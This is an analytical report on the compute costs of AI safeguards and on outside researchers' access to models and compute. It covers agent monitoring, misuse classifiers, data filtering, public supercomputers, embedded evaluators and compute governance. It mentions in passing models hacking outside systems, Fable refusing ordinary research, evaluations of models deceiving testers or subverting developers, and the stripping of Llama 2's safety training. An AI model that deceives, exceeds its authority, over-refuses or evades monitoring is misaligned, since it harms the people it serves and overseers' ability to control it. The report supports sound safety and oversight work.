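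In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitored, though the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. The company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and used models at least as capable as Sol, its leading model at the time. For Astra, a stronger model it was about to release, it monitored all inference with tools.

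A rough upper bound gives an idea of the scale. If half of the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 served inference, and the company had monitored all of it at 20 per cent, the overhead would have been

1.74 million × 0.5 × 0.2 = 174,000 H100e.

That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2023, which was about 103,000 H100e. Renting that much compute would cost around $3 billion a year at the prices OpenAI's competitors have paid.

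The real overhead for serving customers must have been smaller, since ordinary conversations without tools were not monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute it monitors. But the calculation leaves out the research half of the fleet, where reinforcement learning also involves much inference, and OpenAI has more chips now than at the end of 2025. The monitored share has probably grown too, since OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool-using inference by customers when it released Astra in September, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

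A spokesperson said in August that the 20 per cent reflected internal research and that customers would not pay for it. If so, the monitoring takes compute away from OpenAI's other uses. The work also delayed training. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it extended the monitoring and strengthened its research environments, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

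### Classifiers against misuse

Anthropic has published the most detailed cost figures for misuse classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used the examples to train two classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. The second reassesses the answer with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. In an automated test, the share of attacks that got through fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

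A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a much cheaper system. They first made the classifier more expensive, by having one larger model read each answer together with the request, which caught more attacks but cost 50 per cent more. Then they divided the work. A small classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier cost a third as much to run as the large one, so the total was

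⅓ + (0.1 × 1) = 0.43

of what the large classifier would have cost on all traffic. More than three quarters of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, simply because it read everything.

The next step was to replace that first reader with a probe, which uses activations the main model has already computed. A probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B multiplies each of the activation's 3,584 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. This takes about 7,000 operations per token, compared with about 18 billion for the model itself. Even a probe that uses every layer needs only a tiny fraction of the model's computation.

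| Version | Cost compared with the previous version | Extra compute for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | | 23.7% |
| One larger classifier for both together | 1.5 times | about 36% |
| Small classifier first, then a large one | about a fifth | about 7% |
| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | about an eighth | about 1% |

The 36 and 7 per cent figures are calculated from the reported ratios, and are approximate because the classifiers and the models they guarded changed over time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller one. In a month of monitoring traffic on another model, the new system flagged only 0.05 per cent of it, so the saving did not disadvantage ordinary users.

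Google uses much the same design for Gemini. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper that reviews such systems, Google's probe passes about 8 per cent of traffic to a language model, and the combination costs around a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. Sending 8 per cent of traffic to the language model should alone cost about a twelfth as much, so either the escalated messages are much shorter than average or the two numbers come from different settings. The design also suits smaller developers. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B to test a probe that can be made more elaborate term by term. The probe stops after the simplest calculation in clear cases and continues only in uncertain ones. This often matched the accuracy of the full probe with little more computation than the simplest one.

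A classifier costs money to test as well as to run. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to defeat the new system. Without that work, the company could not have known that this cheaper system was at least as good as the expensive one. A small developer would have to pay for similar testing or accept more doubt about how well its classifier works.

OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead seems likely to fall, but Anthropic's classifiers are weak evidence for how far. Their overhead fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent in a year. OpenAI already uses classifiers that need little computing power for its first stage, however, so its estimate presumably includes that saving. Its monitors also have a harder task. A misuse classifier looks for a few forbidden subjects, while a monitor for misbehaving agents has to determine whether a long series of individually normal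 actions adds up to something the user never authorised.

### Safeguards that cost little to run

A developer can also change the model itself, which adds a one-time cost but no cost each time the model runs. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the model's general programming skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to publish a model that would advance the state of the art in hacking.

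Filtering takes little compute. A classifier has to read the training data once, and reading takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training. The cost of filtering as a share of training is therefore

classifier's parameters / (3 × model's parameters).

A classifier with 1 billion parameters would add about 5 per cent to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model. On the $29,000 training run in the earlier example, that is about $1,400. The share shrinks as the model grows and would be half a per cent at 70 billion parameters.

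*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing explicit hacking material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3. The score rose by 57 points between K3 and the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, and the removal lowered it by less than 10. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. Much of that training was in programming, and someone who can repair software can often find its weak points, so it is not surprising that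 the removal had a modest effect. Filtering probably works better for subjects that depend on specialised facts than for skills that develop through ordinary work.

The British institute's tests also suggest that the filtering had a limited effect. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to do about as well as a leading Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi might have done better without the filtering, but the institute had no unfiltered version to test. Moonshot could compare results with and without filtering only because it had trained a second version, which must have cost a good deal more than the filtering itself.

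Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is another one-off expense, and it can be small. Lee and colleagues ran self-generated safety training on two H100s. But a developer has to do it, and do it well. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports that when it and its British counterpart tested the earlier Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

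### What a small developer can afford

A developer with 10,000 H100e might use half of them to serve customers. A classifier system like Anthropic's latest would occupy about 50 H100e if the overhead stayed at 1 per cent, or a few hundred if the developer's models were much smaller than Claude Opus 4. Monitoring everything the way OpenAI monitors its agents would take 1,000. A large company would need the same percentage, but the small developer has only 5,000 H100e for research, and losing a fifth of those would prevent it from running experiments it needs to keep up. It could limit this monitoring to agents with access to sensitive systems and use probes for the rest.

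Almost any developer that can train a model can therefore afford data filtering, safety training and probes. A company with a steady income from its service can also afford a probe backed by a classifier, if it can borrow most of the design from published work. Full monitoring of agents is expensive for developers of any size. A developer that cannot afford it can still give its agents fewer permissions, which takes no compute but makes them less useful.

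Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, however much compute they own. Moonshot can run classifiers on its own service, but not on copies of Kimi that other people run on their own hardware. Any protection in those copies must be in the parameters. Filtering the training data is attractive because it is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. But hacking is too closely tied to programming to filter out, so the remaining choice is whether to publish the parameters at all. That decision depends on tests that cost a small company as much as a large one. OpenAI could easily afford the $320,000 for eight rounds of agent benchmarks, but a developer with a few million dollars a year would probably run one round with a low token limit, and could then publish a model without knowing how dangerous it was.

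## What researchers and governments outside the companies can obtain

People outside the frontier developers can get compute from public supercomputers, government grants and the companies themselves. The amounts are tiny by the companies' standards. The largest allocation a single project can request on Britain's main public machine would run about 160 chips for a year, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. But 160 chips are plenty for most of the safety research described above. Access to the companies' models is harder to get, and the companies decide who may study them and how closely.

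### Public compute in the United States

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science, launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. It gives researchers time on government supercomputers, along with cloud credits, data and models from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. NSF reports more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far. The pilot was meant for researchers and educators in the United States, according to Scientific Computing World's *NSF establishes operations centre for national AI research resource*.

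NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026. In September NSF instead announced a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The programme still depends on NSF's budget and its partners' willingness to contribute. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish the programme in law.

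Reports of the centre's funding differ. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) described a plan to spend $35 million a year for up to five years. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) gives $35 million as the five-year total and cites the award number, so the lower figure is probably right. That is $7 million a year, enough to rent about 400 H100s year-round at $2 an hour each. But the centre's job is to coordinate providers, run the website through which researchers apply, and train users. Its partners supply the chips, and NSF's announcement doesn't give a total.

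Earlier proposals for the National AI Research Resource asked for $2.25 billion (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, *Resource Democratization*, 2024). At $2 an hour per H100, that would buy about 1.1 billion H100-hours. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied the same amount of computing in 27 days.

Researchers who receive free computing time still need money for salaries, and NSF has been cutting grants while it expands NAIRR. GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency began mass cancellations in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged some projects too focused on diversity. The cancelled grants included work on detecting deepfakes.

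NSF also funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, a more specialised service based at Northeastern University that is particularly useful for interpretability. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared hardware. Researchers send it short programs that read or change a model's activations, so they don't need enough chips of their own to hold the model. The service can't do this for closed models because it doesn't have their parameters.

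California is planning a public cluster called CalCompute. A 2025 state law created a consortium to design it and set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for a report, but made the work conditional on state budget funding.

### Public compute in Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation and 8-bit speed as the H100, so the machine is equivalent to about 5,400 H100s. The same page lists Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 slower Intel chips. The government's *AI Research Resource* page now names Zenith, also at Cambridge, as the second machine.

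By 2030 the UK government will have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or £350 million every three or four days.

The European Union has larger machines and plans to build much larger ones. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. The EU has set up "AI factories" around it and other public supercomputers to offer computing time and technical help to European researchers and start-ups. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were B300s, each site would have more than 200,000 H100e.

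| Public resource | Approximate H100e | Share of OpenAI's use in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single project on Isambard-AI, spread over a year | 160 | 0.01% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One planned EU gigafactory, if it used B300s | over 200,000 | over 11% |

Climate scientists, biologists and many others also use these machines, so safety researchers get only part of their capacity. OpenAI's compute had been growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, a gigafactory that opened two years after that December would have less than 1 per cent as much compute as the company.

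Even a small fraction of OpenAI's compute can be a lot. Under the assumptions used earlier for training costs, Isambard-AI could complete Kimi K2.5's final training run in about a month if it did nothing else. The final run for Grok 4, a model of about the same ability, would take it more than seven years. Neither estimate includes the experiments before a final run.

### Who can use the British machines

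Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three ways to apply. UKRI is the public agency that funds British research.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers at UK universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations registered in the UK | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
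| AI Open Access | Projects within the "AI for Science" priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

Training one 7-billion-parameter model for a study like *Deep Ignorance* takes about 14,600 H100-hours. A Gateway allocation would cover two thirds of one run, and the largest Open Access allocation would cover 96 runs. Training all the original Gemma Scope autoencoders would take about 44,000 hours, more than four times the Gateway limit but less than the Open Access minimum. A university team with a project of that size would have to split it up or justify asking for more.

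Safety research also doesn't fit Open Access well. Open Access priorities include materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, biology, quantum technology and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". The last of these might cover some safety projects, but safety isn't listed separately. The UK government's *AI Open Access call* gives the last deadline as 17 July 2026, while Gateway has no closing date. The call and UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* both state that neither route provides money, so applicants need another source of salaries.

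The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fills part of this gap with the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. According to UK AISI, the fund awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and can add cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects in eight countries. The average was £450,000 per project, and fewer than 8 per cent of applications succeeded. A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026.

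The fund's compute comes from Amazon, an American company. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) puts the contribution at £5 million in cloud credits. At $2 an hour per GPU, this would cover renting roughly 370 H100s for a year, though Amazon may charge more. If the first 60 projects had shared the credits equally, each would have received about £83,000, enough at that price for three full runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*, with some left for analysis. Anthropic is also a partner in the project.

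### Credits and free tokens from companies

AI companies also give outsiders credits for running their models. In 2025, OpenAI's programme for outside researchers offered up to $1,000 in credits per researcher. That is less than the cost of the inference that the median OpenAI researcher used in two days in August 2026, but it is still enough for a small study of how a finished model behaves.

Anthropic's fellowship provided much more, about $15,000 a month for compute in 2025. That is slightly more than the median OpenAI researcher's inference, which comes to $600 per working day. Anthropic chooses and supervises the fellows, so the programme produces more safety research but little independent scrutiny of Anthropic.

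AI companies give evaluation organisations more free access than they give other outside researchers. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. If each member of a six-person METR team used as much inference as the median OpenAI researcher, the team would use about $900,000 worth a year at customer prices. A foundation or government could afford to cover that instead of the companies.

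### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the companies they assess, where they can study models during training, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has urged. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't observe by sending questions to a model.

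In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

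*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can remove non-public information, but METR may then tell readers that it did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

Under the older terms, Anthropic could have blocked a METR report entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, with only Anthropic's internal report to work from. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

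The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more private data. It agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but disagrees on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is useful evidence that an embedded evaluator can publish unwelcome findings, though the disagreement was mild.

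OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors, each with its own subject and terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact non-public information; METR can disclose this |
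| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within agreed access and resources | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of selected internal alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |
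| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that was due to start in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their full chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and pays for the compute, but it doesn't pay Transluce.

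If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it can tell OpenAI, and the complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can't publish the result, but it can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, under an agreement that limits what Apollo can publish. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. The limits cover conversations as well as documents. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

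In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The terms in the table seem to support both criticisms. OpenAI may grant broader access later, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

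### Whether compute is what holds outsiders back

The best survey of AI researchers on this question is from mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. Gelles and colleagues invited participants from a pool of about 27,000 people who had published at leading AI venues and 3,900 industry researchers, all in the United States. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

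Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire more researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had also abandoned or rejected projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

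Still, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute. The heaviest users worried most about getting enough. University researchers were more likely than industry researchers to say their needs had grown faster than their access, but the two groups were about equally worried about the future.

In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project. But the survey counted hours on all GPUs equally, and an A100 provides less than a third of the computing power of an H100. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have had cheaper, slower chips.

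The low response rate also matters, since fewer than 2 per cent replied if everyone in the pool was invited. People also tend to choose research they can do with the resources they have. A university researcher who never considered training a large model would not report giving up on one for lack of chips.

Other evidence points to a growing gap. Gelles and colleagues cite Ahmed and Wahed, who found that elite universities had crowded less prestigious ones out of the leading AI venues since 2012, partly because of differences in compute. The supercomputer census described earlier shows hardware shifting from governments and universities to companies. These findings are compatible with the survey's because they concern who has compute or publishes papers, not what researchers think they need.

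None of them asked about access to closed models, which has become much more important for safety research since 2022. A forum post from the summer of 2026, *Model access for third-parties*, lists five reasons why outsiders may be unable to use models as company employees do, in what its author considers decreasing order of severity:

1. The company never releases its best model.
2. The company releases it months after its own staff start using it.
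3. The public version refuses requests that an internal version would accept.
4. The model costs too much, or usage limits are too low.
5. Outsiders can't train the model for their own tasks.

The post ranks cost fourth because its author thinks philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour if companies sold outsiders their best models at the ordinary price. The author considers delay a bigger problem, expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, and argues that this gap will matter more as AI speeds up research. The estimate that insiders' advantage could grow from 2-fold to 60-fold depends on a very aggressive forecast. Companies do use models internally before releasing them, though the delay is sometimes shorter than the author expects. OpenAI's researchers were using Astra by early August 2026, and customers got it in September.

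Researchers who replied to the post gave examples of the third problem. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue" for experiments on controlling misbehaving models. Another said Anthropic's Fable had often refused to help with ordinary strategy research. According to the discussion, Apollo did not have a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research, while METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before its release. An evaluator with only the restricted version may learn how well the safeguards work but underestimate what the model could do without them.

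One reply also distinguished using a model from studying it. Researchers who want help with programming need the strongest model available, but those studying why a model cheats may prefer a weaker one if they can inspect its activations and train it further. For such studies, an open-weight model on a public machine can be better than free credits for a closed one. Ten H100s can hold Z.AI's 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, and a Gateway allocation would be enough to run them for about six weeks.

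Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identifies seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model and stolen login details. The risks depend on the type of access, which ranges from sending the model questions to inspecting its parameters and training data. The paper proposes matching precautions to each type, so a company doesn't have to choose between full access and none. Google supported the project, so the paper's considerable attention to companies' security concerns isn't surprising, but a stolen frontier model would be a serious problem for everyone else too.

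### What differs outside the United States

A researcher's country largely determines which public machines they can use. NAIRR serves the United States, and the British machines serve people and organisations in Britain. The University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn* requires projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. A safety researcher in India or Brazil can't use any of these programmes without a partner in the right country. The Alignment Project is more open and has funded teams in eight countries, but it had more than 13 applicants for every grant.

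Those who can't get public compute can rent commercial compute, usually from an American company or on machines with American chips. Isambard-AI itself runs on Nvidia chips. A country that owns its machines can decide who uses them, but it will still depend on American suppliers to replace those machines.

National institutes face a larger version of the same problem, because they have to assess models that their countries could not have trained. AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It can do this without a frontier-sized cluster, since even its most expensive run of a long hacking task cost less than $60, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test a closed model before release. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements, but the US government has much more authority over the companies than Britain's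 does.

Foreign evaluators may also need the US government's permission to test American models. One researcher wrote that access to any non-public American model might now require it. If so, a company could be unable to share a model with a foreign institute even if it wanted to. Open-weight models avoid this obstacle, and AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after Moonshot published its weights.

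### Whether company support makes outsiders dependent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest under the rules for financial auditors.

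Gyges published this a month before Anthropic announced the METR team's terms, and some of those terms support the team's independence. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and its announcement says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR has also published a disagreement. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and METR would then lose the information it needs for its next report.

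Dependence can affect what people say even if no company threatens them. In the forum discussion, researchers debated whether METR should reveal what special access it has. One argued against it, because other groups would then ask for the same access and companies might decide that granting it was more trouble than it was worth. This person wrote of the companies that outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". Others strongly objected that evaluators shouldn't make the companies' arguments for them. The exchange shows that at least one supporter of outside access would accept less openness to keep companies cooperative, but it doesn't show that METR has softened any finding.

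Outside evaluators may have no better option than to accept the companies' help. Public machines will probably always have less computing power than the companies do, and even one as large as OpenAI's would not give an evaluator access to OpenAI's training records or an unreleased model. Evaluators who refused company help would be more independent but could examine less.

That reply is convincing about models and records but much less so about compute. Eight rounds of the agent tests described earlier would cost about $320,000, and a year of inference for a team of six about $900,000. Governments and foundations can pay these amounts, and evaluators could then choose how many tests to run without asking the company for more tokens. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources, and that shortage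 is the part of the problem outside money can most easily solve. However, a public budget would not stop a company from withdrawing access or setting a usage cap too low for the evaluator to spend the money.

Most other safety researchers don't need a company's permission, because they can study open-weight models on public machines. More places on schemes like Gateway, with allocations of 10,000 to 50,000 hours and some money for salaries, would probably help them more than a public cluster built to compete with OpenAI's.

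## Whether concentration makes safeguards easier or harder to require

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies' goodwill because few laws require the companies to give them access. A government could require it, but people disagree about whether the concentration of compute would make that easier. Some argue that one government can oversee a few large clusters more easily than many scattered ones. Others say an American lead gives developers time to make their models safe. Critics of concentration reply that safety then depends on what the US government and a handful of companies happen to want.

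### Overseeing a few large clusters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects with limited capacity. Governments can find large clusters of chips, measure them and restrict access to them, and few companies make or run the equipment. The strongest models need such clusters, so a government with authority over them can set conditions on model development. Most of the clusters are in the United States, which would let one government do this for most frontier development.

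Large clusters are hard to hide. Independent analysts with no legal powers already find them in satellite images. An owner could build underground, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

Safeguards are harder to apply to smaller clusters. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report clusters with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Isambard-AI has about a tenth of the speed that required reporting, yet it could handle the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

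Thresholds based on training compute have the same weakness. Biden's order set one at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, calls such thresholds a useful proxy for deciding which systems need extra testing. But Kimi K2.5 stayed below both thresholds and scored as well as Grok 4, which used 50 times the EU threshold in training. A threshold can identify the developers most likely to produce something new, but it misses some who catch up with less compute.

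A regulator could also know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. Cloud companies' records help, because they show how much each customer used. At the speed assumed earlier for training costs, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The records would therefore rule out a customer who rented only 5 million hours, but they wouldn't show whether one who rented 100 million had trained such a model, run thousands of experiments or run a model for public use. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud companies, so a regulator would need records from all of them.

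To tell these uses apart, someone has to monitor the workload, which could expose trade secrets and private data. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to check a workload without revealing its contents, but present these methods as exploratory.

Cloud records also don't help with developers that use their own companies' chips. Three of these, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, had about half of the compute of the five frontier developers compared earlier. A regulator would have to rely on those companies' logs or send inspectors.

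The November 2026 US rule on remote access applies even to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, but its legal basis is export control, so it doesn't cover chips sold to a data centre in Texas. The US government would need a different law to put safety conditions on most of the world's largest clusters.

The most serious objection is that a finished model can be copied out of the cluster. A model like GLM-5.4 can fit on ten H100s, which draw about 15 kilowatts, far too little for anyone to notice from outside. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators cannot reliably find every copy, and that someone could steal a closed model and run it elsewhere. Safeguards in a published model may not last. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

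The paper responds that governments must therefore regulate development as well as use. That is persuasive for new frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. It doesn't work for a model whose developer is outside American jurisdiction, even when it runs on American chips.

Bresnick (2026) reports in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that offer Chinese models to customers around the world. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The November rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers computing power provided to Chinese companies, and these data centres' customers are mostly not Chinese.

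Bresnick worries that American infrastructure helps Chinese developers gain revenue and influence. The same facts are partly encouraging for safety, because the US government has authority over Amazon and could require it to screen requests before a Chinese model answers them, much as Anthropic screens requests to its own models. Screening would make misuse harder for people who rely on commercial services, but not for anyone who has ten chips and a downloaded copy of the model.

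### Using a lead to buy time

Chinese developers can match many American models within months, so overseeing only American clusters would not delay a dangerous ability for long. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for a longer lead and describes two scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its export controls, stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and gets 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese developers stay close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) adds that the country that leads in supplying compute will have "critical leverage" over the rules for using it.

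Anthropic has a large commercial interest in this argument, because the policies it recommends would deprive competitors of chips and promote American AI abroad. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But CNAS, a think tank that doesn't sell models, reaches a similar view of the lead, so the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

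The best Chinese and open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind the best American models, so the United States doesn't have a 12-month lead now. In the simple formula used earlier, ending distillation would give the United States a lead of about 11 months, and also doubling the compute gap would increase it to 14. The formula's inputs are only illustrative, but the results suggest that reaching Anthropic's range would require both a wider gap in chips and an almost complete end to distillation.

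Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might accelerate Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Nvidia held 90 per cent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had nearly 41 per cent of it in 2025. Faster Chinese chipmaking is unlikely to close the gap by 2028, because Huawei still produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The possibility of faster chipmaking is a stronger objection to a plan that depends on keeping the lead for decades.

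A lead over China also doesn't stop American companies from racing one another. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several developers share the frontier, all of them American. Their leads over each other can be very short, as when GPT-5 passed Grok 4 a month after Grok 4 was released. According to Basu, OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products on 29 September 2026, the same day The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings. The warnings came months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. Chinese competition may have contributed to the hurry, but OpenAI's closest competitors were American.

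A company may delay development despite competition. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve its monitoring, even though it led China by only a few months. But no company can count on its American rivals to stop too.

A longer lead would therefore be most useful if American developers agreed to slow down together, or if a law required them to. Suppose they worked at half speed while a rival four months behind continued at full speed. The rival would catch up in eight months. A rival 18 months behind would need three years. A rival that depends on copying and distillation would also slow down, because it would have less to copy, so even the present lead may allow a longer slowdown than this arithmetic implies.

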